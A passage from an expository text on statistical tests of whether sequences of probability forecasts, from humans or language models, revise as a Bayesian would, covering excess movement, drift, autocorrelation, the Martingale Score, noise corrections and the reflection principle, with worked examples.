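M² = Σdₜ⁴ + 2Σ(dₜ² × movement after step t).

No revision can exceed 1, so dₜ⁴ is never larger than dₜ², and the first sum averages at most u. Expected movement after any step equals the uncertainty at that point, which is at most 1/4, so the second part averages at most 2 × u/4 = u/2. The variance of M is therefore at most 3u/2 − u². For a first forecast of 50%, this bound is 0.3125, so the standard deviation is at most 0.559. The one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality then gives a 5% limit of 0.25 + 0.559 × √(0.95/0.05) = 2.69.

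Their 2019 draft also includes a more complicated proof that lowers the limit to 2.065 and a numerical search suggesting that the true limit is about 1.31. To apply these limits to forecasts, suppose a forecast goes from 50% to 80%, then swings between 80% and 20%, and the question resolves on the side of the last forecast.

| Basis for the limit | Limit on movement | 60-point swings needed to exceed it |
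|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality | 5 | 14 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 2.69 | 8 |
| More complicated proof | 2.065 | 6 |
| Numerical search (no proof) | about 1.31 | 4 |

These limits are set for the worst case across all kinds of news, so they are higher than ordinary news requires. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated a long series of independent reports, each right 75% of the time, only 5% of histories had movement above 0.653, and only 0.2% had 1.31 or more. However, a tester who doesn't know what kind of news arrived can't use 0.653 as the limit.

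The tester must also choose the history before looking at its movement. Someone who picks the most volatile of 100 histories has to divide the 5% by 100, which raises the Markov limit from 5 to 500 and the Chebyshev limit from 2.69 to about 25.

### Why one calm history proves nothing

We cannot show from a single history that forecasts move too little. The politician's history without a gaffe has movement of 0.026 if the campaign lasts 10 days and 0.0026 if it lasts 100, and this approaches zero as the campaign gets longer. Half of the politicians who start at 50% have such a history, so any lower limit on movement would reject sound forecasters half the time if the campaign is long enough.

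The same is true at other starting points. If a forecaster gives the politician a 95% chance and he wins, which happens 95% of the time, her forecast can rise gradually to 100% with almost no movement.

Distinguishing such cases from stubbornness requires a collection of histories. Using the same bound on the variance, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the total movement of 200 independent resolved histories starting at 50% should fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. A total below 14.6 would be evidence of too little movement. For 20 histories, the bound gives an upper limit of 16.2 but no lower limit. The Z test is more sensitive if there is enough movement to use it.

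### Questions with several outcomes

The theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers. The tester adds up the squared revisions for every outcome, and measures uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The expected total of the squared revisions equals the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities, which is the expected fall in uncertainty. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in one line and uses it to study language models that choose laboratory experiments.

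With the extension, a tester can treat a whole deadline curve as one question. The January curve for the treaty gives a 10% chance of a signature by March, 15% for April–June, 15% for July–December and 60% for no signature by the end of the year. Suppose the February curve is in order this time, with 8% by March, 22% by June and 34% by December. The probabilities of the same four outcomes are then 8%, 14%, 12% and 66%.

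Movement
= 0.02² + 0.01² + 0.03² + 0.06² = 0.005.

Uncertainty reduction
= (1 − 0.415) − (1 − 0.476) = 0.585 − 0.524 = 0.061.

Excess movement is −0.056. This calculation uses all the deadlines without pretending that the columns of the table are three independent histories.

For a yes-or-no question, the new formulas count both "yes" and "no", which doubles movement and uncertainty but leaves the normalized figure unchanged. The minimum movement for the Z test also doubles, from 3 to 6. A tester should therefore not mix the two versions in one sample.

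### Forecasts of a quantity

Many forecasts are for a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, and forecasters often publish only the expected value. Under Bayesian updating, the expected value is also a martingale, but a tester can't set a limit on the sum of its squared revisions without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

Suppose a company's expected profit is $1 million today. Tomorrow's news has a 99.9% chance of raising it to $2 million and a 0.1% chance of lowering it to −$998 million. The average is 1.998 − 0.998 = 1, which matches today's forecast. If the forecast rises to $2 million, the following day's news has a 99.9% chance of returning it to $1 million and a 0.1% chance of raising it to $1,001 million, which averages to $2 million. If this pattern repeats, the forecast has about a 90% chance of alternating between $1 million and $2 million for 100 days in a row.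 The forecaster would look erratic, although she is updating correctly on small chances of very large gains and losses. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, there is some Bayesian who would almost certainly produce it.

The missing information is the variance, the expected squared distance between the outcome and the forecast. When the variance is known, the theorem holds again, and the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in variance. If a forecaster expects inflation of 3% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the sum of her squared revisions, up to and including the final figure, should average 1. If she forecasts 3%, then 4%, then 2.5%, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the sum is 1 + 2.25 + 1 = 4.25. For a yes-or-no event, with outcomes of 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it can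 be calculated from the forecast alone.

If the forecaster never gave a variance, a tester can use the range of possible outcomes to set an upper limit on the expected sum of squared revisions. For a forecast v between a minimum a and a maximum b, the limit is (b − v)(v − a). A forecast of 60% voter turnout, with possible values from 0% to 100%, has a limit of 40 × 60 = 2,400 squared percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 49 points. Serious forecasters are less uncertain than that about turnout, so this limit would rarely detect excessive revisions. A tester planning to study forecasts of quantities should ask for a standard deviation along with the first forecast.

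## Testing whether the direction of revisions can be predicted

The proof behind excess movement multiplies each revision by a number that is fixed before the news arrives. Any other number known at that time would serve as well. Let p be the present forecast, p′ the next one, and f any quantity calculated from the forecasts so far. Augenblick and Rabin point out that, under Bayesian updating,

average of f × (p′ − p) = 0.

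Nothing a forecaster knew when she made a forecast should help predict how she will revise it. If her treaty forecasts tend to rise in the week after a friendly speech by a minister, she should have raised them on the day of the speech.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Information such as speeches and polls is hard to collect for hundreds of questions, so he tests "weak efficiency", which requires only that a forecast contain the information in past forecasts. The tests below also check weak efficiency, but differ in the predictor they use for f.

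### A constant

The simplest predictor is the number 1, which gives a test for drift. For n revisions with an average of d and a standard deviation of s, the tester computes

t = √n × d/s,

and rejects Bayesian updating at the 95% confidence level if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If 400 revisions average −1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 8 points, t is 20 × (−1)/8 = −2.5. The sample must include the final jumps to 0% and 100%, since leaving them out creates false drift.

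The result also depends on how the questions are worded. A forecaster who is too hopeful about diplomacy will start too high on "Will they sign?" and too low on "Will the talks collapse?" Her revisions will tend to go down on the first question and up on the second, and they may cancel out in a pooled average. The tester has to reword or recode the questions so that "yes" always means the hopeful outcome.

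Drift tests can detect errors that tests of excess movement miss. A forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% is not Bayesian, but her excess movement is zero because the factor 2p − 1 is zero at 50%.

### The previous revision

Nordhaus's test predicts each revision from the one before it:

next revision = intercept + slope × previous revision + error.

When each revision is regressed on the previous one, both the intercept and the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, as they do when a forecaster absorbs news slowly. Suppose some news justifies moving from 40% to 48%, but each week the forecaster covers only half the remaining distance. Her first three revisions are +4, +2 and +1 points, and the slope is 0.5. A negative slope means that revisions tend to reverse, as when a forecaster jumps from 40% to 55% on a rumour and returns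 to 40% a week later.

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests.

The test works only if the target stays the same. Franses (2019), in *Professional Forecasters and January*, applied it to monthly consensus forecasts of next year's economic growth in 13 countries and regions. With every monthly change included, 12 of the 13 slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But "next year" changes each January, so the change since December compares forecasts for two different years. When Franses left out the January changes, all 13 slopes were positive and 12 were significant.

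A further regression gave January and February their own slopes, because February's revision still follows the January jump. The slope for the rest of the year was between 0.30 and 0.83, so a forecast that rose by 0.1 points in May tended to rise by another 0.03 to 0.08 points in June. This doesn't prove that any one forecaster was slow to update, because an average of many forecasts also changes gradually if forecasters update in different months.

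The regressions without January also had negative intercepts for all 13 countries and regions. After a month without a revision, the next month's revision averaged between −0.01 and −0.05 points, possibly because forecasters start too high for each new year and then lower their figures. Franses found that the January changes tended to be upward, which he attributes to optimism.

A single question rarely has enough revisions for a regression like this. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes pooling revisions across events to make the test more powerful. Each revision must then be paired with the previous one for the same question.

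### Short and long intervals

If successive revisions are uncorrelated, the average movement should be the same whether the tester uses every forecast or every other one. For two successive revisions a and b, (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, and 2ab averages zero. The variance-ratio test checks this by dividing the movement over longer intervals by the movement over single steps.

| Forecast history | Movement, every forecast | Movement, every other forecast | Ratio |
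|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 40%, 50%, 45%, 55%, 50% | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.2 |

A ratio above 1 means revisions tend to continue, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to reverse. With intervals of two steps, the ratio is roughly 1 plus the correlation between successive revisions. Longer intervals combine the correlations over several steps, which helps if the tester doesn't know how long a correction takes. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, used such a comparison to reject the random-walk model for weekly stock returns between 1962 and 1985.

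Someone testing probability forecasts has more information than an investor studying share prices, because the expected movement of a resolved history is known to be p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. The excess-movement test compares actual movement with this amount. The variance-ratio test is less powerful because it has to estimate the amount from the data.

Studies of share prices often use overlapping intervals, such as Monday to Wednesday and Tuesday to Thursday, to get more observations from the same data. Augenblick and Rabin warn against doing this with probabilities. By Tuesday the forecaster has usually resolved some of her uncertainty, so a series that starts on Tuesday has less expected movement than one that starts on Monday.

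### The present forecast

The Martingale Score uses the present forecast as the predictor. He and colleagues fit a straight line to the revisions from many questions:

revision = intercept + M × present forecast + error.

The slope M is the score. Ordinary least squares gives

M = Σ(revision − average revision)(forecast − average forecast) / Σ(forecast − average forecast)²,

which is the covariance of the revisions and forecasts divided by the variance of the forecasts. It should be zero, and a standard t-test shows whether it differs from zero by more than chance.

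Suppose four questions start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the forecaster revises them to 15%, 42%, 58% and 85%. The revisions of −5, +2, −2 and +5 points average zero. In squared percentage points, the numerator is 150 − 20 − 20 + 150 = 260 and the denominator is 900 + 100 + 100 + 900 = 2,000, so M is 0.13. The expected revision rises by 1.3 points for every 10-point increase in the starting forecast.

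A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise and low forecasts tend to fall, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that forecasts tend to move towards the middle.

He and colleagues also tried predicting only the direction of each revision, and report that the results looked random because direction alone ignores the size of the change. A deeper objection is that the direction of a sound forecaster's revisions can be predictable even though the revisions average zero, as in the treaty example.

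A score of zero doesn't rule out every pattern. If forecasts of 20% and 80% both tend to rise while those of 50% tend to fall, the line can still be flat. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) recommend plotting later forecasts against earlier ones, since the points should cluster around the diagonal at every level. They also regress revisions on several earlier forecasts at once, and all the slopes should be zero.

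### How the score relates to excess movement

Excess movement uses the predictor 2p − 1, which is twice the forecast's distance from one half. The Martingale Score uses p. The two tests are therefore closely related. Write d for the revision p′ − p. Then

Average excess movement
= average of (2p − 1)(p − p′)
= −2 × average of (p × d) + average of d
= −2 × covariance of p and d + (1 − 2 × average of p) × average of d
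= −2 × M × variance of p + (1 − 2 × average of p) × average of d.

The third line replaces the average of p × d with the covariance plus the product of the two averages. The fourth uses the definition of M. When the revisions average zero, the last term disappears:

Average excess movement = −2 × M × variance of the starting forecasts.

In the example with four questions, the variance of the starting forecasts is 0.05, so average excess movement is −2 × 0.13 × 0.05 = −0.013. Averaging the excess movement of each question gives the same result, (−0.030 + 0.004 + 0.004 − 0.030)/4 = −0.013. A positive Martingale Score therefore means that the forecasts moved too little for the certainty they gained, and a negative score means that they moved too much.

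The two tests can disagree when forecasts drift. If a forecaster lowers every forecast by 5 points, M is zero because the revisions don't depend on the forecasts. But if those forecasts average 30%, excess movement is (1 − 0.6) × (−0.05) = −0.02.

Rewording a question can also change the Martingale Score. Suppose one forecast goes from 20% to 25% and another stays at 30%, which gives a slope of −0.5. If the tester asks the second question in its opposite form, that forecast stays at 70% and the slope becomes −0.1. Average excess movement is 0.015 either way, because reversing a question changes the sign of both 2p − 1 and p − p′. A tester whose questions have no natural "yes" side should therefore use excess movement or include each question in both forms. Including both forms makes the forecasts average one half and the revisions average zero, so the simple link always holds.

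### Which errors produce which sign

Augenblick and Rabin describe four common errors with one formula. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the strength of a report is the factor by which it should multiply them. A favourable report that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 4, and an unfavourable one has a strength of 1/4. The forecaster computes

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ × (strength of the report)ᵇ.

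A Bayesian has a = b = 1. The next table shows a forecaster who correctly starts at 20% and receives one report of this kind. The errors are the same ones that produced the ratios in the previous section, with the weight doubled or halved.

| Error | Weight | Average next forecast | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | b = 2 | 27% | Positive |
| Neglect of earlier evidence | a = 1/2 | 29% | Positive |
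| Underreaction | b = 1/2 | 18% | Negative |
| Confirmation bias | a = 2 | 7% | Negative |

Neglect of earlier evidence pulls forecasts towards 50% because the forecaster partly forgets why she was at, say, 20%. Overreaction makes her go too far in both directions, but it also moves her towards the middle on average, because news that contradicts a forecast can move it further than news that supports it. If she starts at 20%, an unfavourable report might take her to 2% when she should fall to 6%, an error of 4 points. A favourable report might take her to 80% when she should rise to 50%, an error of 30 points.

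These signs hold for any single report if the starting forecast is correct and isn't 50%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that they also hold over a long series of reports when the forecast starts at 50%, for overreaction and underreaction of any strength. For confirmation bias, their proof requires a to be above 2, and for neglect it requires a to be below about 0.32 when reports are right 70% of the time. Milder cases usually had the same sign in their simulations, but the sign can reverse within an individual history. For example, a forecaster with mild confirmation bias may still be near the wrong answer after many reports, and the evidence will then move her forecast back through 50%.

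A wrong starting forecast can also reverse the sign. If a forecaster says 80% when the evidence supports 60%, later news will tend to lower her forecast towards 50%, which looks like overreaction even if she updates correctly on each report. If she says 60% when the evidence supports 80%, her forecast will tend to move away from 50%, and she will appear to underreact.

Adding the outcome to the forecast history can reverse the sign of excess movement when confirmation bias is strong. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, trusts her first report and treats everything afterwards as confirming it. If first reports are right 75% of the time, she will become almost certain of the wrong answer in a quarter of cases, and the outcome will then move her by nearly 100 points. Those final revisions alone add about 0.25 to her average movement, as much as a Bayesian's total. Her earlier revisions push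 her total above that, so she now has too much movement. Computing excess movement with and without the outcome helps reveal this pattern.

The same person may also overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Excess movement could therefore be positive in weeks of minor news and negative when a major report arrives.

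The sign alone only sorts the errors into two pairs. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what a Bayesian would forecast, so she can tell the errors in each pair apart by comparing movement and uncertainty reduction separately with their correct values. For example, underreaction makes both too small, while strong confirmation bias eventually makes movement too small and uncertainty reduction too large, as long as the forecaster never learns the outcome.

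### How well the tests detect errors

Augenblick and Rabin compared several tests on simulated forecasters. In each history, the forecaster started at 50% and received 100 reports, each with a 75% chance of being right. The next table shows how often each test rejected Bayesian updating in samples of 100 histories.

| Simulated forecaster | Excess movement | One-lag autocorrelation | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
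| Bayesian | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Underreaction (b = 0.85) | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreaction (b = 1.2) | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Neglect of earlier evidence (a = 0.95) | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias (a = 1.2) | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is correct | 6% | 6% | 52% |

Excess movement was much better at detecting the first three errors. The autocorrelation test detects them only indirectly, because a forecast that is now above 50% has usually been rising. The test was even weaker with five earlier revisions as predictors, detecting each of the four updating errors no more than 7% of the time.

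The forecaster with the wrong starting point always forecasts somewhat too high, so her forecasts tend to drift down. This produces positive excess movement when her forecast is above 50% and negative excess movement when it is below. The two largely cancel, so the test can miss her error. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this may be an advantage for researchers who want to study reasoning rather than starting beliefs.

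With smaller samples, the test for excess movement detected underreaction, overreaction and neglect much less often: 9–13% of the time with 10 histories and 23–25% with 30.

The comparison favours excess movement partly because the simulated errors push forecasts towards or away from 50%, which is what the test measures. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that an autocorrelation test may do better if a forecaster overreacts and then corrects herself at the next forecast. They didn't include the Martingale Score, which is newer. It would probably have performed much like excess movement on the four updating errors, because the simulated forecasts average about 50%, which makes the extra term in the formula relating the two measures close to zero.

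### Why ordinary correlation tests reject sound forecasters

The autocorrelation results above come from a version of the test that allows the size of revisions to vary. Without that adjustment, a simple correlation test wrongly rejected Bayesian updating in 67% of samples of 100 histories. The Ljung–Box and Box–Pierce tests, which combine correlations over several steps, rejected it in 100%.

A forecaster near 50% can make large revisions, while one who is almost certain usually makes tiny ones. Large revisions therefore cluster together, and a sample contains much less information than its size suggests. The ordinary formulas don't account for this because they assume that revisions are about equally variable throughout a history.

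Suppose each of 100 histories begins at 50% and has ten daily revisions, each equally likely to be +5 or −5 points, followed by 90 days without news. The ordinary formula uses all 10,000 daily revisions, including the zeros, and gives the correlation between successive revisions a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. But only 900 pairs of successive revisions are both nonzero, so the true standard error is √900/1,000 = 0.03. The test rejects when the correlation is more than 0.0196 from zero, which will happen about half the time even though every forecaster is Bayesian.

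The remedy is to regress each revision on the previous one with heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which most statistical software offers. These standard errors reflect the actual variation in each part of the data, so the 90 quiet days no longer count as evidence. *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) also found the variance-ratio test more reliable than Box–Pierce when the size of changes varies.

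A second problem is that correlations ignore scale, which robust errors don't fix. Suppose two politicians take turns speaking until one makes a gaffe and loses the election. If the chance of a gaffe is 1 in 1,000 on each turn, a sound forecast of either politician's chance of winning alternates between 49.975% and 50.025%, and there is a 90% chance that this continues for 100 turns. Every revision reverses the one before, so the correlation is −1 and the test rejects the forecast. Swings between 1% and 99% would give the same correlation, although a Bayesian would almost never produce them.

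Requiring a total movement of at least 3 guards against this mistake. Augenblick and Rabin proposed this minimum for the excess movement test, but it is a sensible precaution for the other tests too. In their simulations with reports that were right 95% of the time, the excess movement test falsely rejected in 35% of samples of 10 histories, and the robust one-lag test in 37%. Ten histories starting at 50% have an expected total movement of only 2.5, which is below the minimum. With 30 histories, the false rejection rates were still 15% and 13%, so a larger sample is safer when news comes in a few big pieces.

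### Choosing a test

The tester should choose the predictor before looking at the revisions, because with enough predictors one will appear to work by chance. If she runs four tests, she can divide the 5% error rate by four, which raises the threshold for the test statistic from 1.96 to 2.50. All the tests also need standard errors clustered by event and, where several people forecast the same events, by forecaster.

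| Suspected error | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking, or starting forecasts that are too high or too low | Drift | Average revision differs from zero |
| Slow adjustment to news | Autocorrelation (Nordhaus's regression) | Positive slope |
| Overreaction that the forecaster corrects at the next forecast | Autocorrelation | Negative slope |
| Continuation or reversal over an unknown number of steps | Variance ratio | Above 1 for continuation, below 1 for reversal |
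| Entrenchment of high and low forecasts | Martingale Score | Positive score |
| Overreaction or neglect of earlier evidence | Excess movement | Normalized figure above 1 |
| Underreaction or confirmation bias | Excess movement | Normalized figure below 1 |

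## Why a sound forecaster can fail these tests and a poor one can pass

A tester sees only the probabilities a forecaster wrote down, which may differ from what she believed. If they differ at random, even a perfect Bayesian will appear to revise her beliefs too much.

Let p be the forecast she would give on average and e the measurement noise, so the record is q = p + e. Suppose the noise averages zero, has variance s², and is unrelated to her forecasts or to the noise in the next record, e′. Then

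Recorded excess movement
= average of (2q − 1)(q − q′)
= average of (2p − 1 + 2e)(p − p′ + e − e′)
= average of (2p − 1)(p − p′) + 2 × average of e²
= 0 + 2s².

The other products average zero because the noise is unrelated to everything it multiplies. Noise adds 2s² to movement, since each revision contains the noise of two records. It leaves uncertainty reduction unchanged, because it lowers the recorded uncertainty by s² at both ends.

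If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the bias is only 0.0008 per revision, but it grows with every recorded forecast, while the expected total of a Bayesian's real movement is fixed. If a question starts at 50% and the noise stays at 2 points until it resolves, 10 recorded forecasts produce a total bias of 0.008 and a normalized excess movement of 1.03. With 100 forecasts, these rise to 0.08 and 1.32. The total bias is therefore largest for questions that take a long time to resolve and have forecasts recorded daily.

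Noise also makes the Martingale Score negative:

Recorded score
= covariance of (q′ − q) and q / variance of q
= covariance of (p′ − p + e′ − e) and (p + e) / (variance of p + s²)
= −s² / (variance of p + s²).

A record that is too high by chance counts as a high starting forecast, and the next record will usually be lower. If the starting forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, noise of 2 points gives a score of −0.01 and noise of 5 points gives −0.06. This noise can hide a positive score but can't produce one. It doesn't bias the drift test, because it averages to zero.

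Augenblick and Rabin simulated the effect of noise in the recorded forecasts of a Bayesian who starts at 50% and receives 20 reports, each right 75% of the time, before learning the outcome. They made the noise smaller near 0% and 100% so that it could average zero without pushing any recorded forecast outside that range.

| Range containing 95% of records when the forecast is 50% | Approximate standard deviation | Normalized excess movement |
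|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.3 points | 1.001 |
| 5 points | 1.3 points | 1.006 |
| 10 points | 2.6 points | 1.022 |
| 20 points | 5.1 points | 1.084 |

Doubling the noise roughly quadruples the bias, as the s² in the formula implies. The bias stays small here because the reports soon bring most forecasts close to certainty, where noise can change them only slightly.

### Measuring the noise and removing it

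With a language model, the tester can measure the noise by repeating questions, as in a deadline check. If she has many questions, she needs only two answers to each question per day, based on the same documents. If the two answers are a and b, the average of (a − b)² is 2s², which is the amount to subtract from excess movement.

Suppose the average excess movement is 0.0030 per revision, the average uncertainty reduction is 0.010, and the average squared difference between paired answers is 0.0008. Subtracting 0.0008 from 0.0030 gives a corrected excess of 0.0022, and the normalized figure falls from 1.30 to 1.22. The formula includes only the noise in the forecast before each revision, so the tester doesn't need to repeat the question on the last day.

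She can also avoid the subtraction by using one answer, a, as the predictor and the other, b, as the start of the revision. Excess movement is then the average of (2a − 1)(b − next forecast). The Martingale Score becomes the covariance of (next forecast − b) and a, divided by the covariance of a and b. Because the noise in a is independent of the noise in b, neither figure is biased.

Repeated asking isn't possible with old records. In their study of language models that choose biochemical experiments, Akke and colleagues used a second model to infer what the models believed. It read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability that an ingredient belonged to the best candidate. These estimates were noisy, and the researchers estimated the noise from the histories themselves.

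Their method uses the fact that successive revisions share a record. If one record is too high by chance, the revision leading to it is too high and the next revision is too low by the same amount. For a Bayesian, the product of successive revisions therefore averages −s². The correction has three steps:

1. Multiply each revision by the one before it, and average the products.
2. Multiply the average by −2 to estimate the bias. If the result is negative, use zero.
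3. Subtract the estimate from average excess movement.

If the products average −0.0004, for example, the estimated bias is 0.0008. For the Martingale Score, the researchers instead use the previous forecast, whose noise affects neither the present forecast nor the revision that follows it:

corrected score = covariance of revision and previous forecast / covariance of present and previous forecasts.

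They checked both corrections on 300 simulated campaigns by a perfect Bayesian, adding about as much noise as they had estimated in the real data.

| Measure | Bias predicted by the formula | Uncorrected result | Corrected result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.0397 | −0.0352 | +0.0021 (−0.0029 to +0.0068) |
| Excess movement | +0.0250 | +0.0241 | −0.0013 (−0.0041 to +0.0015) |

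Without the corrections, both measures would have wrongly shown overreaction.

The correction to excess movement can also remove a real error, because it treats every tendency of revisions to reverse as noise, when a forecaster may reverse because she overreacted. Suppose she goes from 40% to 55% on a rumour, returns to 40% the next week, stays there for a week, and then repeats the pattern. Her excess movement averages 0.015 per week. The products of her successive revisions average −0.0075, and the estimated bias is twice the size of that average, or 0.015, so the corrected figure is zero. Repeated asking avoids this problem, so it is the better method whenever the tester can use it.

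### Whether random changes of mind are errors

Augenblick and Rabin derived the 2s² bias but didn't subtract it from their results. They argue that if large fluctuations are random changes in what a person really believes, it may be right to conclude that the person is not Bayesian. They also calculated that noise would need a standard deviation of 13 points at a forecast of 50% to explain the normalized figure of 1.20 they found for human forecasters, which they consider implausibly high for measurement error. Akke and colleagues instead treat noise as a bias to remove.

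The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the noise can enter at different points. If one model misreads another's reasoning trace, the mistake is not evidence about the model that wrote the trace. But if a person wakes up more optimistic for no reason and would bet on her new forecast, the change is a fault in her beliefs.

Variation in a language model's answers is harder to classify. It is noise if we take the model's belief to be its average answer over many runs. But a bettor could profit from it by selling to the model when its answer is high and buying when it is low. As with deadline checks, it makes sense to report both the uncorrected figure, for users who ask once, and the corrected figure, for a system that averages many runs.

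### Other faults in the record

Rounding can hide a forecast's movement or exaggerate it, so rounding errors don't behave like independent noise. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% will record no change if her forecast moves between 51% and 54%. If it moves between 54% and 56%, she will record swings between 50% and 60%, which amount to 25 times the true movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, rounding to the nearest 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% gave normalized figures of 0.998, 0.999, 1.001 and 1.094. When they kept the rounding at 5% and varied the reliability of the reports, the figure ranged from 0.986 to 1.050. Rounding produces no consistent bias that could be subtracted, so it is better to ask for unrounded answers.

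When questions are correlated, a sound forecaster's expected excess is still zero, but a chance result can look like overwhelming evidence against them. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an 80% chance to each of 40 events that all depend on the same party winning an election. If that party loses, all 40 forecasts fall to zero, each with an excess movement of 0.48. Total movement is 25.6, well above the Z test's minimum of 3, and the 40 excesses are identical, so their standard deviation is zero. But the forecaster has been surprised only once, by an outcome that had a 20% chance. The minimum is useful only if the tester counts independent events.

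A change in a question's wording can make a forecaster appear to have revised a belief when only the question has changed. If the organisers decide in March that an initialled draft will count as a signature, a forecast may rise from 30% to 45% because the condition is now easier to meet. The tester should end the old forecast history at that change and start a new one. A clarification of ambiguous wording doesn't require a new history, because the forecaster should already have allowed for both readings, and learning which one applies is ordinary new information.

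Replacing one model version with another causes the same problem. If the old version would forecast 40% and the new one forecasts 52% on the same evidence, the 12-point gap is a difference between two forecasters. The tester can exclude the revision that spans the replacement without biasing the average, provided she does so because of its date and not its size. Providers may change a model without notice, so it helps to repeat a few old questions with fixed documents at every round. If the average answer to these questions shifts by more than noise would explain, the model or its settings have probably changed. The average forecast of a human panel can similarly jump when members join or leave.

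Finally, the tester has to decide whether to add the outcome to each history. Vovk requires that observations be recorded in full under rules fixed beforehand. Forecasters who choose when to report can break this rule even if every forecast is sound. Suppose a forecaster at 40% is equally likely to move to 60% or 20%, but reports only the moves to 60%. Each recorded revision then has an excess movement of 0.04. Adding the outcomes brings the expected average excess back to zero. In the unreported cases, the record goes straight from 40% to the outcome of an event with a 20% chance, which gives an average excess of −0.04 and offsets the reported cases.

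In Augenblick and Rabin's data on human forecasters, adding outcomes raised the average excess movement from 0.0098 to 0.0137 but lowered the normalized figure from 1.32 to 1.20. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the average uncertainty reduction more than doubled. A comparison of two forecasters is therefore fair only if it includes outcomes for both or for neither.

### Must a forecaster trust her future self?

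The martingale property assumes that a forecaster will keep her information and apply Bayes' rule to what she learns. She may have good reason to doubt that she will do both.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. If a forecaster supposes that her later forecast for an event will be r, her present forecast on that supposition should also be r. Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that this roughly means treating one's future self as an expert, so that the present forecast equals the expected future one. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published a related result in 1983, showing that a person's present estimate of any quantity should equal what she now expects her later estimate to be.

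Van Fraassen's original defence was a Dutch book. Suppose the treaty forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be at 60% in February, but also thinks that the treaty would then really have only a 40% chance. A bookmaker offers her three deals, each of which she considers fair at the time:

1. Today he buys a contract from her for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the countries sign. He gets his money back if her February forecast is not 60%.
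2. Today he also sells her a contract for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if her February forecast is 60%.
3. In February, if her forecast is 60%, he sells her a treaty contract for 60 cents.

If her forecast is 60% in February, the two treaty contracts cancel and leave him 20 cents. He loses 5 cents on the other contract, so he gains 15 cents in total. If her forecast is not 60%, he keeps the 5 cents.

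In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) criticises both the Reflection principle and this kind of argument. In his best-known example, a person expects a drug to make her confident that she can fly. Reflection would require her to be confident of that now, which is absurd. He also compares a person at two times with a married couple who disagree. A bookmaker can buy a contract from one spouse at 40 cents and sell it to the other at 60, but the couple's certain loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational. Similarly, the forecaster who expects to be at 60% may be right to distrust that future forecast if it would come from wishful thinking.

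Van Fraassen (1995) compares such cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. Van Fraassen responds with a more general principle that doesn't depend on Dutch books. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she might later have. This principle alone doesn't solve the drug case, because every opinion she might later have is a confident one.

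The objection could also threaten Bayesian updating. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether a wrong answer about reflection should make us distrust all betting arguments that span two dates, including the one for Bayes' rule. Briggs answers with a test for separating the good arguments from the bad. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that a bookmaker is certain to profit from someone who violates reflection only under doubtful assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, only people who update by Bayes' rule are safe from a sure loss, and they are safe even if they violate reflection.

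A forecaster who is certain that she will keep her information and update correctly on true evidence automatically satisfies reflection, so the exceptions don't undermine the martingale property. For a tester, they mean only that a failed test can have causes other than poor reasoning.

### Forgetting

Suppose the treaty forecaster learned in January whether the negotiators had published a draft, and moved to 76% or 28%. By June she has forgotten which it was. If she has no other evidence, the reasonable forecast is her original 40%, because she again has to average over the two possibilities. Returning to 40% produces an excess movement of 0.187 from 76% and 0.053 from 28%. Weighted by their chances of 25% and 75%, these average 0.086. She appears to overreact, even though she has correctly used everything she remembers.

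A language model is in the same position if the tester starts a new conversation in June without the documents it had in January. The tester should supply them again unless she wants to count the forgetting as a fault of the whole system.

In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) accepts reflection for learning and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other losses of knowledge. Roughly, a forecaster who knows less than she used to should defer to her earlier self. Returning to 40% satisfies this principle because 40% is the best guess at what she believed when she knew about the draft.

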